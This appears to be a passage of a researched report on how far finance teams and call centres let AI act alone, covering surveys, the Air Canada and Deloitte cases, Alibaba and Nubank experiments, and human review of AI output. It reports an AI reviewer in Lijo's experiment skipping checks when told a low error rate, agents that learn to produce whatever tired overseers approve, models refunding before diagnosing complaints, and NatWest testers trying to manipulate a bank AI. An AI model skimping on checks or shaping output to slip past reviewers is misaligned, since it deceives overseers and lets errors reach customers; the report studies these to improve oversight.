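Mercor, which supplies expert-made data to AI developers, built the test with Ramp, which sells finance software. The test was strict, marking an answer wrong if it missed one detail. Developers have also released stronger models since July, so these figures probably understate what AI can do now. The test covered bookkeeping, so even a good result would not show whether AI can judge what investors need to know.

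### What would finance chiefs let AI do alone?

Not all finance chiefs treat forecasting and publishing differently when deciding what AI may do. PYMNTS Intelligence's *CFOs Push AI Forward but Keep a Hand on the Wheel* (2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 60 CFOs at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Only one in five used AI for real-time forecasts and simulations. In the same survey, 52% would let AI make suggestions about cash or the timing of payments on its own, and fewer than one in three would let it run the month-end close on its own.

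In later years, 58% of the CFOs would accept AI that produces compliance reports and filings autonomously. This is surprising if publication is the step that most needs a person. But "compliance reports and filings" may include routine tax and regulatory forms, and the CFOs were describing what they might accept in future. With only 60 respondents, the true share among such companies could easily be anywhere from 46% to 70%.

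These answers are also more than a year old. According to KPMG's *Global AI in Finance 2026* (2026), active use of AI in finance departments has more than doubled in two years, so the share that forecasts with it has probably grown.

Finance staff may not always practice the oversight they believe in. In a survey that the accounting-software company Maximor AI commissioned, 97% of respondents called human oversight critical for accurate accounting data, according to CFO Dive. In another vendor's survey, Medius' *AI and Trust* (2026), 45% of finance professionals said their team often acted on AI recommendations without human intervention. But the two surveys asked different people, and acting on a recommendation to pay an invoice early is very different from filing a report.

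### What happens when nobody catches the error before release?

In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. The employment department had paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for the report, which reviewed the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published it earlier that year, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

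Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed in the new version that its staff had used a generative AI model. The department said the recommendations had not changed. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of the fee.

This report was a policy review, not a set of accounts, but the failure came at the same step. Using AI for the draft would have done no harm if someone had spent a few minutes looking up each reference before Deloitte delivered the report. The department could also have checked the references before publishing. Both organisations put their names to the report, and an outside reader found the errors.

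Deloitte advises companies to validate AI output and to make someone accountable for it. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) also recommends appropriate human oversight wherever AI could affect material amounts in the accounts.

A 2026 poll suggests that errors often get through in finance, although the company behind it sells tools for checking documents. Macabacus polled users of its software in finance and professional services, and Under30CEO reports the results:

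- 87% used AI at least weekly for financial models and client presentations.
- 23% worked at a company with all four of the checks that Macabacus asked about.
- 62% thought that at least one AI error had reached a client or a senior colleague in the past year.

The four checks are a named reviewer, a list of approved tools, a fact check, and a check that the document matches the company's brand. The brand check has little to do with accuracy, but a company that verifies every figure and skips the brand check would fall outside the 23%. The poll therefore probably makes controls look weaker than they are.

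The 62% includes errors that reached a senior colleague, although the headline of the press release, Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a* (2026), mentions only clients. If that colleague was the reviewer and caught the mistake, the control worked. The figure is also based on what respondents believed had happened, and Macabacus gives the size of its user base, 75,000, but not how many people answered.

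A survey by Workiva, which sells reporting software, is slightly firmer evidence because it covered errors that internal auditors had found. According to Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, 26% of the finance, audit and sustainability executives surveyed said their internal audits had detected AI errors that reached the board or people outside the company. In the same survey, 84% were somewhat or very confident that AI output in an annual report would be accurate even without human review.

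## What should AI in a call centre be allowed to see and do?

For most calls, the AI should see only the customer data needed for the call and suggest replies to an employee, who decides what to tell the customer. It can answer simple questions alone if it hands the case to an employee as soon as it can't resolve it. If it can issue refunds, the payment system should enforce a limit on the amount.

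A company has to decide what the AI may see at the same time as what it may do, because the risk of each depends on the other. An assistant that reads a client's whole file can do limited harm if only an employee sees its suggestions, but if it answers clients itself, callers can try to get the data out of it.

### Five levels of access

Suppose Ana phones her bank because a company called MRB Digital has charged her card 79 euros and she doesn't recognise the name. The table shows what the AI could see at each level of access. Masking means software hides or replaces details such as names and card numbers before the AI reads the record.

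| Level of access | What the AI sees in Ana's case | Gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public help pages | How to dispute a charge, and by when | It has no private data to leak | Its advice is too general to answer her question |
| Masked fields | The charge, the date and the merchant, without her name or card number | It can explain that MRB Digital is a streaming service | The remaining details may still identify her |
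| The fields this call needs | Also her earlier payments to MRB Digital and any report of a lost card | It finds that she paid 79 euros on the same date last year, so this is probably an annual subscription | The bank may choose the wrong fields |
| The whole file | Also her salary, missed loan payments and old complaints | It can help if she changes the subject | A leak exposes much more, and irrelevant facts can affect the reply |
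| The right to change the file | The same, and it can block her card or change her phone number | It can finish the job | A fraudster who deceives it can take over her account |

Help pages can't answer Ana's question, because the answer is in her payment history. Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, got much better results after it let its AI do more than search help pages. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that helps customers who are waiting for a new card. The first version could only search the help pages or transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could also look up the customer's details and the card's delivery status, and eventually order a replacement.

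Nubank tried these versions on real customers. The best ones scored 37 points higher than the first on the net promoter score, which is the percentage of customers who would recommend a service minus the percentage who wouldn't. The share of customers who solved their problem without help from a person rose by 29 percentage points. Besides giving the AI access to customer data, Nubank gave it step-by-step procedures, shortened its replies and added a way to detect frustrated customers, so it is unclear how much of the gains came from the data.

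For these calls, Nubank's AI has three tools, which look up the customer's profile, check the delivery and reissue the card. The tools return only the fields the AI needs, although the systems behind them often hold dozens more. Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Nubank, explain that irrelevant details can mislead the model. Restricting access can therefore make replies more accurate as well as safer.

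It also helps the company comply with the GDPR's limit on the use of personal data. For Ana's call, the bank can easily justify showing the AI her earlier payments to MRB Digital, but not her missed loan payments. The GDPR also requires the data to be adequate for the purpose, and the AI has too little if it treats the charge as fraud because it can't see last year's payment. The limit covers what employees see too, so a bank can't use its staff's access to justify giving the AI the whole file.

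The bank doesn't know why Ana is calling until she says so. The AI could start with masked fields and get access to others once she has explained the problem. If she then asks for a higher credit limit, it would need different fields. Somebody has to list the fields for each type of call, and calls that fit no list should go to an employee.

### How can callers get data out of the AI?

AI can leak customer data without a technical fault. A caller who knows a customer's date of birth might pretend to be that customer, claim to have moved house and ask which address the bank has on file. An employee who only gets suggestions from the AI can refuse to read out the address, but if the AI answers callers itself, nobody checks the reply before the fraudster hears it. An AI that answers alone should therefore have less access to customer data than one that assists an employee.

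*Human-in-the-Loop AI* (Carter, 2026), a guide in the trade publication CX Today, recommends bringing in a person before the AI restores access to an account or changes payment details, for example when the caller's voice or device doesn't match the bank's records. The guide reports that Pindrop flagged about one in 127 calls to retail contact centres as fraudulent. Pindrop sells fraud detection and benefits if the problem looks large, but even at a tenth of that rate, a centre with 20,000 calls a month would receive about 16 fraudulent ones.

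Customers can also try to manipulate the AI through what they write. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner et al., 2026) describes how the British bank NatWest tested an AI that questions customers about suspicious payments. Testers sent it invented chat histories and computer code, and tried to make it reveal its internal reasoning. The bank fixed the weaknesses they found, then repeated the same attacks. In a separate test, NatWest's filters detected manipulation attempts and hate speech with more than 98% accuracy.

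That is a good result, but a fraudster can keep trying. If a filter stops 98% of attempts and a fraudster makes 50, there is about a 64% chance that at least one gets through. So the bank should also limit what a successful attempt can achieve, for example by having the software release only the record of the customer who has logged in.

Data can also leak from the logs of what the AI did. Nubank masks sensitive fields in these logs, restricts who can read them and deletes them on a schedule. Its contracts forbid outside AI suppliers from training their models on its data.

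### Suggest, draft, reply or refund?

The AI's possible actions form a second scale. The table uses Ana's call again and assumes that the AI has the fields it needs.

| Action | What happens in Ana's call | Gain | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | The AI advises the employee to ask about streaming subscriptions | New staff know what to ask | It distracts experienced staff |
| Draft | The AI writes a full explanation, which the employee can edit or send | It saves typing | The employee sends it unread |
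| Reply | The AI tells Ana that the charge is an annual subscription | She gets an answer at once, even at night | A wrong answer can bind the bank |
| Refund | The AI pays back the 79 euros | The case is closed in one call | The bank pays money it doesn't owe |

With the first two actions, a person approves what the AI does before it takes effect. When the AI replies or issues refunds by itself, a person at most monitors it and can step in.

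Carter uses a similar scale of drafting, recommending and committing, and requires approval only for committing, which means changing a customer's money, identity or access. The scale has no separate step for replying to customers, although a reply can also cost the company money.

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused Moffatt a refund.

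Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers don't have to check one part of it against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

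A small-claims decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked. Still, limiting the chatbot's access to private data would not have prevented this mistake, because it didn't need any to make it. A company can reduce the risk by having the AI quote approved text on prices, deadlines and refunds instead of writing its own.

### Why AI refunds too early

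*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven AI models handle complaints. Its 2,500 cases were based on real complaints that customers posted on X to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery services. Another AI played the customer and revealed details gradually, depending on what the model being tested said.

The models often offered compensation before they had identified what had gone wrong, and larger offers didn't make up for this. Qwen3-32B offered 40.2% more compensation than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but an AI judge rated Qwen3-32B's handling of the complaints lower.

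The models did much better when they had the customer's full side of the story from the start. They already had the company's record of the case, so this result doesn't justify giving them the whole client file. They needed to ask the customer better questions.

Giving the models a procedure to follow also helped. GPT-5's average score rose from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5, while the compensation it offered fell slightly. The customers were simulated, so the test can't show how real people would have reacted.

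If Ana has forgotten her subscription, a quick refund would be a mistake, and MRB Digital would charge her again next year. The bank's system could block any refund until the AI has recorded whether she knows the merchant and whether she has cancelled. With a 50-euro cap, as in the earlier refund example, her 79-euro refund would also need a supervisor's approval.

An AI may also repeat a command if the payment system doesn't answer clearly, so Ana could get 79 euros twice. Gupta and colleagues recommend designing every such command so that a second identical request has no further effect.

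NatWest's AI asks customers questions, sorts each case into fraud, scam or dispute, and passes the customer to the right team. It doesn't make refunds. Ana's case would be fraud if a stranger had used her card, a scam if someone had tricked her into paying, and a dispute if MRB Digital had charged her after she cancelled.

In about 3,000 simulated cases, the AI, using GPT-5, sorted customers 30.6% more accurately than NatWest's old phone menu. When the bank's own experts played the customers, the improvement was 16%. Atreya and colleagues, who work for the bank, report only these improvements, not the accuracy itself, so outsiders can't tell how many customers would still reach the wrong team.

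### Does AI help when it only makes suggestions?

The best-known evidence on AI suggestions comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer support workers for a large business software company, most of them in the Philippines. The AI tool followed each chat and showed the worker suggested replies and links to technical documents. Workers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and customers never saw the tool's output directly. The tool made no suggestion on topics where it had too little training data.

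The company introduced the tool gradually, and 1,636 workers eventually got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes in each worker's results with those of colleagues who didn't have the tool at the time. Managers decided who got it first, so this was not a randomised experiment. A pilot with about 50 workers, some of them chosen at random, gave similar results.

With the tool, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Each chat took 3.7 minutes less, and workers could handle more chats at once. Customer satisfaction hardly changed.

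The least skilled and least experienced workers gained most, resolving about 30% more problems per hour. Workers with the tool performed as well after two months in the job as others did after more than six. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly. The developers had given more weight to top performers' chats when training the tool, so it may mainly have passed on what the best workers already knew.

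The tool was built on GPT-3 and dates from 2020–21, so today's models could probably make better suggestions. But a later experiment with a newer suggestion tool found smaller average gains. In January and February 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave that tool to 2,895 workers chosen at random from 5,940 customer service workers with less than a year's experience.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that access to the tool shortened chats by only 1.1% and raised ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

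The effects were small partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Alibaba also didn't change what workers could offer customers, so faster or friendlier replies couldn't solve problems that required more than workers were allowed to offer, and a better model wouldn't have changed that.

Averages also hid large differences between workers. Ratings rose by 0.812 points among the fifth of workers with the lowest previous ratings and fell by 0.283 points among the top fifth. The gain in the bottom fifth looks too large to come entirely from a tool they used in about 39% of their chats. Some of it may come from workers recovering after an unusually bad month, and some of the drop in the top fifth may come from workers returning to normal after an unusually good one.

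Ni and colleagues do have other evidence that the tool hurt the top group. When these workers used it, they spent more time in other chats and took 8.6% longer to reply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small drop in quality among the best workers. A call centre could therefore switch suggestions on for new staff and let experienced staff choose whether to use them.

When workers at Alibaba used an AI suggestion, they sent it unchanged about three times as often as they edited it. Many of the suggestions were probably good enough to send as they were. But a company that relies on staff to remove private details from drafts should check whether staff do so, or keep those details away from the AI.

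### What happened when AI answered Alibaba's customers?

In August 2024, Alibaba let AI answer customers itself on Taobao, its shopping platform. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which involved 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the AI, while the other 345 worked as before. The AI was available from 15 to 31 August, and chats from the first two weeks of the month served as a baseline.

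Software first sorted the chats, and only 5.8% concerned standard problems that the AI could take. For workers in the supervising group, the AI handled these chats. It read the order and earlier conversations, asked questions and followed the company's standard procedures.

The worker was a human on the loop, who monitored the AI while handling other chats and could take over at any time. The software also handed a chat to the worker if the AI couldn't handle the request or the customer seemed frustrated.

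| Chats | Duration | Customer rating (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Those the AI could take | −16.8% | −0.412 |
| Those left to people | −1.8% | +0.091 |
| All | −3.2% | No clear change |

The AI therefore saved time on its own chats, but customers liked those chats less. Customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within seven days. A second analysis, by hour instead of by day, found that this repeat rate rose by 2.5 percentage points for the chats the AI could take.

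Ratings rose in the chats left to people, probably because workers could give those customers more attention. The workers switched away from them less often and spent less time in other chats.

The average rating held up partly because the AI took so few chats. If both effects stayed the same size, the average would start to fall once the AI took more than about 18% of chats. The benefit for the other customers might grow as the AI freed up more of the workers' time, but the experiment didn't test this.

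Wang and colleagues then compared 11,069 of the AI's chats with ones that a person had handled from start to finish. They matched the chats on details such as the type of problem, the worker's past performance and how upset the customer sounded in their first message.

| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Rating | Customer came back within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
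| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.858 | No clear change |
| The software handed over a problem beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.524 | −3.2 points, on weak evidence |
| The software handed over a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.928 | +6.0 points |

The percentages for duration come from a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates large falls and understates large rises. In ordinary percentages, the chats the AI handled alone were about 48% shorter, and the chats with frustrated customers were about 50% longer.

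All the time saved came from the one-third of chats that the AI finished alone. In each of the other groups, it took longer for the AI to try and a person to take over than for a person to do the whole job.

The solo chats also received much lower ratings, although these customers didn't come back more often and the monitoring software had detected no need to intervene. Wang and colleagues think that customers disliked how the AI communicated. If so, handing chats over sooner would solve only part of the problem. A company also can't assume that customers are satisfied just because its monitoring software raises no alarm.

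### When should the AI hand over to a person?

The Alibaba results suggest that escalation, handing a case from the AI to a person, works best before the customer is angry. When a worker stepped in because the AI had reached its limits, ratings were as good as if a person had handled the whole chat. When signs of frustration triggered the handover, ratings were 0.928 points lower. These handovers came towards the end of the chat, after the customer had become much more negative.

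Workers put less effort into the late cases. They sent about nine messages after taking over, compared with ten after a technical failure. They were also less likely to take the initiative, such as by explaining the next step without being asked. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little hope of rescuing these conversations. Pay may also have contributed, because the quality bonus applied to the chats left to people, but pay for the AI's chats depended on their number.

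The comparison probably overstates the harm of a late handover. It matches chats on how they began, so it compares customers who became frustrated with the AI to customers who may have stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have given a low rating no matter who served them. Customers rated only 446 of the chats in this comparison. Alibaba would have had to randomize when handovers happened to measure the effect of timing properly.

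Early handovers still look like the better policy, because a technical handover took some extra time but did not lower ratings. The AI should therefore hand over when it fails to make progress, without waiting for the customer's mood to change. If it tells Ana that the charge is for a subscription and she replies that she cancelled it in March, it should look for the cancellation once. If it finds nothing, it should pass her to an employee instead of explaining the subscription again.

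Some cases should go to a person whatever progress the AI is making:

- The customer asks for a person.
- The request falls outside the AI's list of tasks.
- The customer seems vulnerable, for example because of a recent bereavement or serious debt.

NatWest uses a separate AI to look for vulnerable customers and others who should be handed over from the automated chat to a person. In tests, it found more than 90% of the cases that needed a handover, so it may miss almost one in ten. A visible button for reaching a person would help some of the customers it misses.

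The employee who takes over should receive the whole conversation, as Nubank's staff do, so that Ana doesn't have to start again. The employee also needs the authority to do something the AI couldn't, such as open a dispute, because otherwise the handover only adds a delay.

Earlier handovers need more staff time, and workers in the Alibaba experiment already handled about three chats at once. Specialists who only supervise the AI could step in sooner, but Wang and colleagues warn that they would deal mostly with frustrated customers and might gradually lose their knowledge of ordinary cases. A company that used specialists would also give up the better ratings Alibaba saw when the same workers kept their own chats. A centre with few angry customers probably doesn't need specialists.

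### Have newer models caught up with staff?

Alibaba's AI dates from May 2024, and models have improved a lot since. Nubank's tests are more recent and also involved real customers. The table shows, for each of five tasks, how much the net promoter score rose with the new version of the AI and how far it remained below the score of the bank's expert staff.

| Task | Change with the new AI | Gap to expert staff |
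|---|---|---|
| Card management | +38.3 points | −1.1 points |
| Explaining products | +12.3 points | −6.2 points |
| Credit limits | +4.5 points | −7.1 points |
| Card delivery | +37 points | −10 points |
| Overdue debts | +40 points | −23.6 points |

The AI came close to staff on card management but remained far behind on debts, where customers are more likely to be worried or ashamed. The real gaps may be wider, because the customers the AI passes to staff probably have harder problems, which would lower the staff's scores. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can improve an AI's score by sending difficult or frustrated customers to people. Nubank doesn't let the AI make final decisions on credit or debt without human oversight.

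For the card-delivery AI, Nubank also compared GPT-4.1 with the newer GPT-5. GPT-5 failed fewer of the bank's quality checks in every category except brevity, and did better with customers. But it replied without looking up the customer's data until Nubank added a rule to check the data first.

This evidence doesn't show whether newer models make late handovers less harmful. Nubank's later versions escalated frustrated customers earlier, but the bank changed so much else that the effect of earlier escalation is unknown.

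### Why Klarna and Commonwealth Bank brought people back

The Swedish payments company Klarna (2024) announced in February that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna compared this with the work of 700 full-time staff, and said that customers were as satisfied as with human staff and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. OpenAI, which supplied the model, said the assistant could also manage refunds and returns. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant's success had changed how Klarna hired, to the disadvantage of applicants who weren't engineers.

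Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that in mid-2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company would use people for VIP service and AI for easy questions. This was a partial reversal, since Klarna kept the assistant. Klarna itself reported the figures for the assistant's first month, and one month is too short to show how customers with unusual problems fared.

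Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, reversed a decision to cut 45 customer service jobs. It had announced the cuts in July 2025, saying that a new AI voice bot was reducing the number of calls. Employees said calls were increasing, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, which also reported that managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission.

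The bank then withdrew the cuts and confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs unnecessary. It apologised to the employees and admitted that its review had not adequately considered all relevant business factors, People Matters reports. The bank didn't publish its call figures, so outsiders can't check how many calls the voice bot resolved or how many customers phoned again. A call centre should measure both for several months before it decides how many staff it needs.

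## Do human reviewers catch AI's mistakes?

Human reviewers usually notice when AI's work visibly fails, but they often miss mistakes that look like correct work. They also tend to check less when the AI is usually right or when they have a lot to review.

Reviewers missed many errors in people's work even before AI. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 221 reviewers at a medical journal read a manuscript with eight planted weaknesses. They found two on average, and 16% found none. In another trial, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

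### Why do reviewers accept wrong suggestions?

One reason reviewers miss AI's mistakes is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

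| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the image each time, so they had the evidence to reject a wrong suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong. But the researchers made up the suggestions, and 12 of every 40 were wrong, which is a higher error rate than most companies would accept. The drop in radiologists' accuracy could be quite different in daily practice.

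In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 38 of 560 judgements, about 7%, an expert replaced a correct initial estimate with the AI's wrong one. The 560 judgements include cases in which the AI was right, so the 7% isn't comparable with the radiologists' results. Time pressure didn't make these mistakes more frequent, but it left the experts' estimates further from the truth.

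Training seems to help reviewers catch AI's mistakes. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 radiology residents, the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among the more advanced residents. The sample is small, and the residents read descriptions of cases instead of looking at images.

AI can also take away the work through which people gain this experience. In a Business Today column, a partner at KPMG in India, which sells AI advice, writes that companies often automate the junior work of credit analysts and claims specialists first. An accounts clerk who has never coded invoices by hand may not recognise the ones that AI typically gets wrong. A company can put its experienced staff on review for now, but it also needs a plan to replace them when they retire.

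### What happens when 50 items a day become 500?

The KPMG partner also warns that a team that reviewed 50 decisions a day may soon face 500. Suppose Mara spends seven hours a day checking AI-drafted replies to customer complaints, and 2% of the drafts contain an error. As in the earlier break-even examples, she takes five minutes on average to find an error, and her chance of finding it is the same in every minute.

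| | 50 replies a day | 500 replies a day | 500 a day with a better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Time per reply | 8.4 minutes | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Mara's chance of catching an error | 81% | 15% | 15% |
| Errors in the day's drafts | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Errors that escape per day | 0.19 | 8.5 | 0.85 |

When the load rises tenfold, about 45 times as many errors reach customers, because there are more errors and Mara misses a larger share of them. If the AI made a tenth as many mistakes, a smaller share of the replies customers receive would be wrong than at the start, but they would still receive more than four times as many wrong replies in total.

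With the better AI, Mara would then find an error in roughly one of every 3,200 replies, or about once every six or seven working days, although the AI is wrong once in 500. If she judges the AI by the errors she finds, she will think it is more than six times as reliable as it is, and may check even less.

The example optimistically assumes that Mara's attention never drops. IDC warns of two ways it might, according to the Cyprus Mail. In cognitive overload, the volume and complexity of the material overwhelm reviewers, who get tired, decide late and miss warnings. In vigilance atrophy, staff grow less alert when a system runs smoothly for a long time. Mara could have both, because the first comes from too much work and the second from too few errors. Patrick Hall of George Washington University says of the second problem in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*: "People just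 aren't great at boring vigilance tasks."

### Are people and AI more accurate together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better than both when people were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

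*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the meta-analysis in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. People were much more accurate with the AI than without it, but still slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with generative AI only, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

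The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any one company. Many of the tasks didn't involve reviewing AI's work, so the figures don't show what share of AI's errors people catch.

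The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways that could explain the results. The finding suggests that an analyst may add more by asking the logistics manager why delivery costs rose, while the AI does the arithmetic, than by approving the AI's finished commentary.

### Do people check less when the AI is better?

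Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Each recruiter had help from one of three AIs or no AI, and those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

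The table shows results for the 32 applications that followed 12 practice ones. The accuracy and time figures for recruiters with AI are the averages for recruiters without AI plus the estimated effect of AI.

| Help | Accuracy of the AI alone | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
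| Stronger AI | 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Near-perfect AI | Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger one. This is the most reliable result, and it supports the idea that people put in less effort when they trust the AI more.

The experiment is better known for finding that recruiters with the weaker AI made better decisions. The evidence for this is weaker than the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* suggests when it calls the results "clear and striking". The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

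Collins (2024) argues in the blog post *Human-AI collaboration* that the more important comparison is with the AI alone. Recruiters using the stronger AI were 74% accurate, while the AI alone was 85% accurate. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in several phrases as well as in the accuracy figure, so it's unclear what made the recruiters behave differently. He concludes that companies should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

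That conclusion fits the experiment, in which recruiters couldn't phone applicants or learn anything beyond the form. In real hiring they can, and the law may require a person to decide. Reviewers can also trust AI too little. Recruiters knew the near-perfect AI was right more than 99% of the time, yet they overruled it in about 15% of cases, almost always wrongly.

Lijo ran a related experiment with an AI reviewer instead of people. A Claude model checked 40 one-page briefs, each containing nine figures from companies' filings, and 30% of the briefs had a wrong figure. The model could look up one figure at a time. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours.

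When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked every figure and no error escaped. When he told it that only 3% of drafts were wrong, a tenth of the true rate, it checked nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. Based on the times assigned in the experiment, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of work later.

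The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so every missed error came from not looking. A warning didn't solve the problem either. In another version, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews it noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

Lijo tested one model with the costs written into its instructions, so the result can't show how a tired human reviewer would behave. It applies more directly to companies that use one AI to check another. These companies shouldn't tell the checking model an error rate they haven't measured, and they can set the number of checks themselves instead of letting the model decide.

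### Why do polished mistakes get through?

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes it had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

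In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Several said they didn't notice they had stopped checking until something went wrong. Work that passes one check may therefore get a worse review, if the reviewer takes the pass as proof that the work is right. A controller who sees that every column in a report adds up may not ask whether the figures come from the right quarter.

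*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 152 incidents in which people failed to catch an AI's error in time. In 114 of them, the wrong output looked just like a correct one. In the other 38, the agent carried the error into its later steps, sometimes too fast for anyone to react. The paper covers only failures, so it can't show how often reviewers catch errors.

Having reviewers do more research doesn't always help. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people searched online to check long answers from GPT-4, now an old model. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. People who already believe an answer may look for pages that support it.

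Surveys of whether people check AI output are therefore weak evidence of whether checking works, since Dissanayake's participants did check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults by Google and the Ad Council. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they checked at least some of the time.

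### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision needs. Their argument, published in August, has four steps:

1. An agent produces plans, commands and results faster than a person can read them.
2. It asks for permission again and again, and the person stops paying close attention to what she approves.
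3. Because the agent does the work, she practises it less and becomes worse at judging it.
4. If the developer trains the agent on her approvals, it learns to produce whatever a tired person approves, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

The third step goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. The fourth step is the most speculative because it depends on how developers use the approvals.

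Mitchell and colleagues rely on earlier studies of automation and on user reports, and didn't follow reviewers over time. Dell'Acqua's experiment offers slight evidence against rapid decline. Recruiters spent less time on the second half of the applications, but their accuracy was about the same. However, the task lasted only about an hour, and loss of skill would take months or years.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They agree that better explanations and logs help, but argue that these won't solve the problem because a tired reviewer has to read the explanations too.

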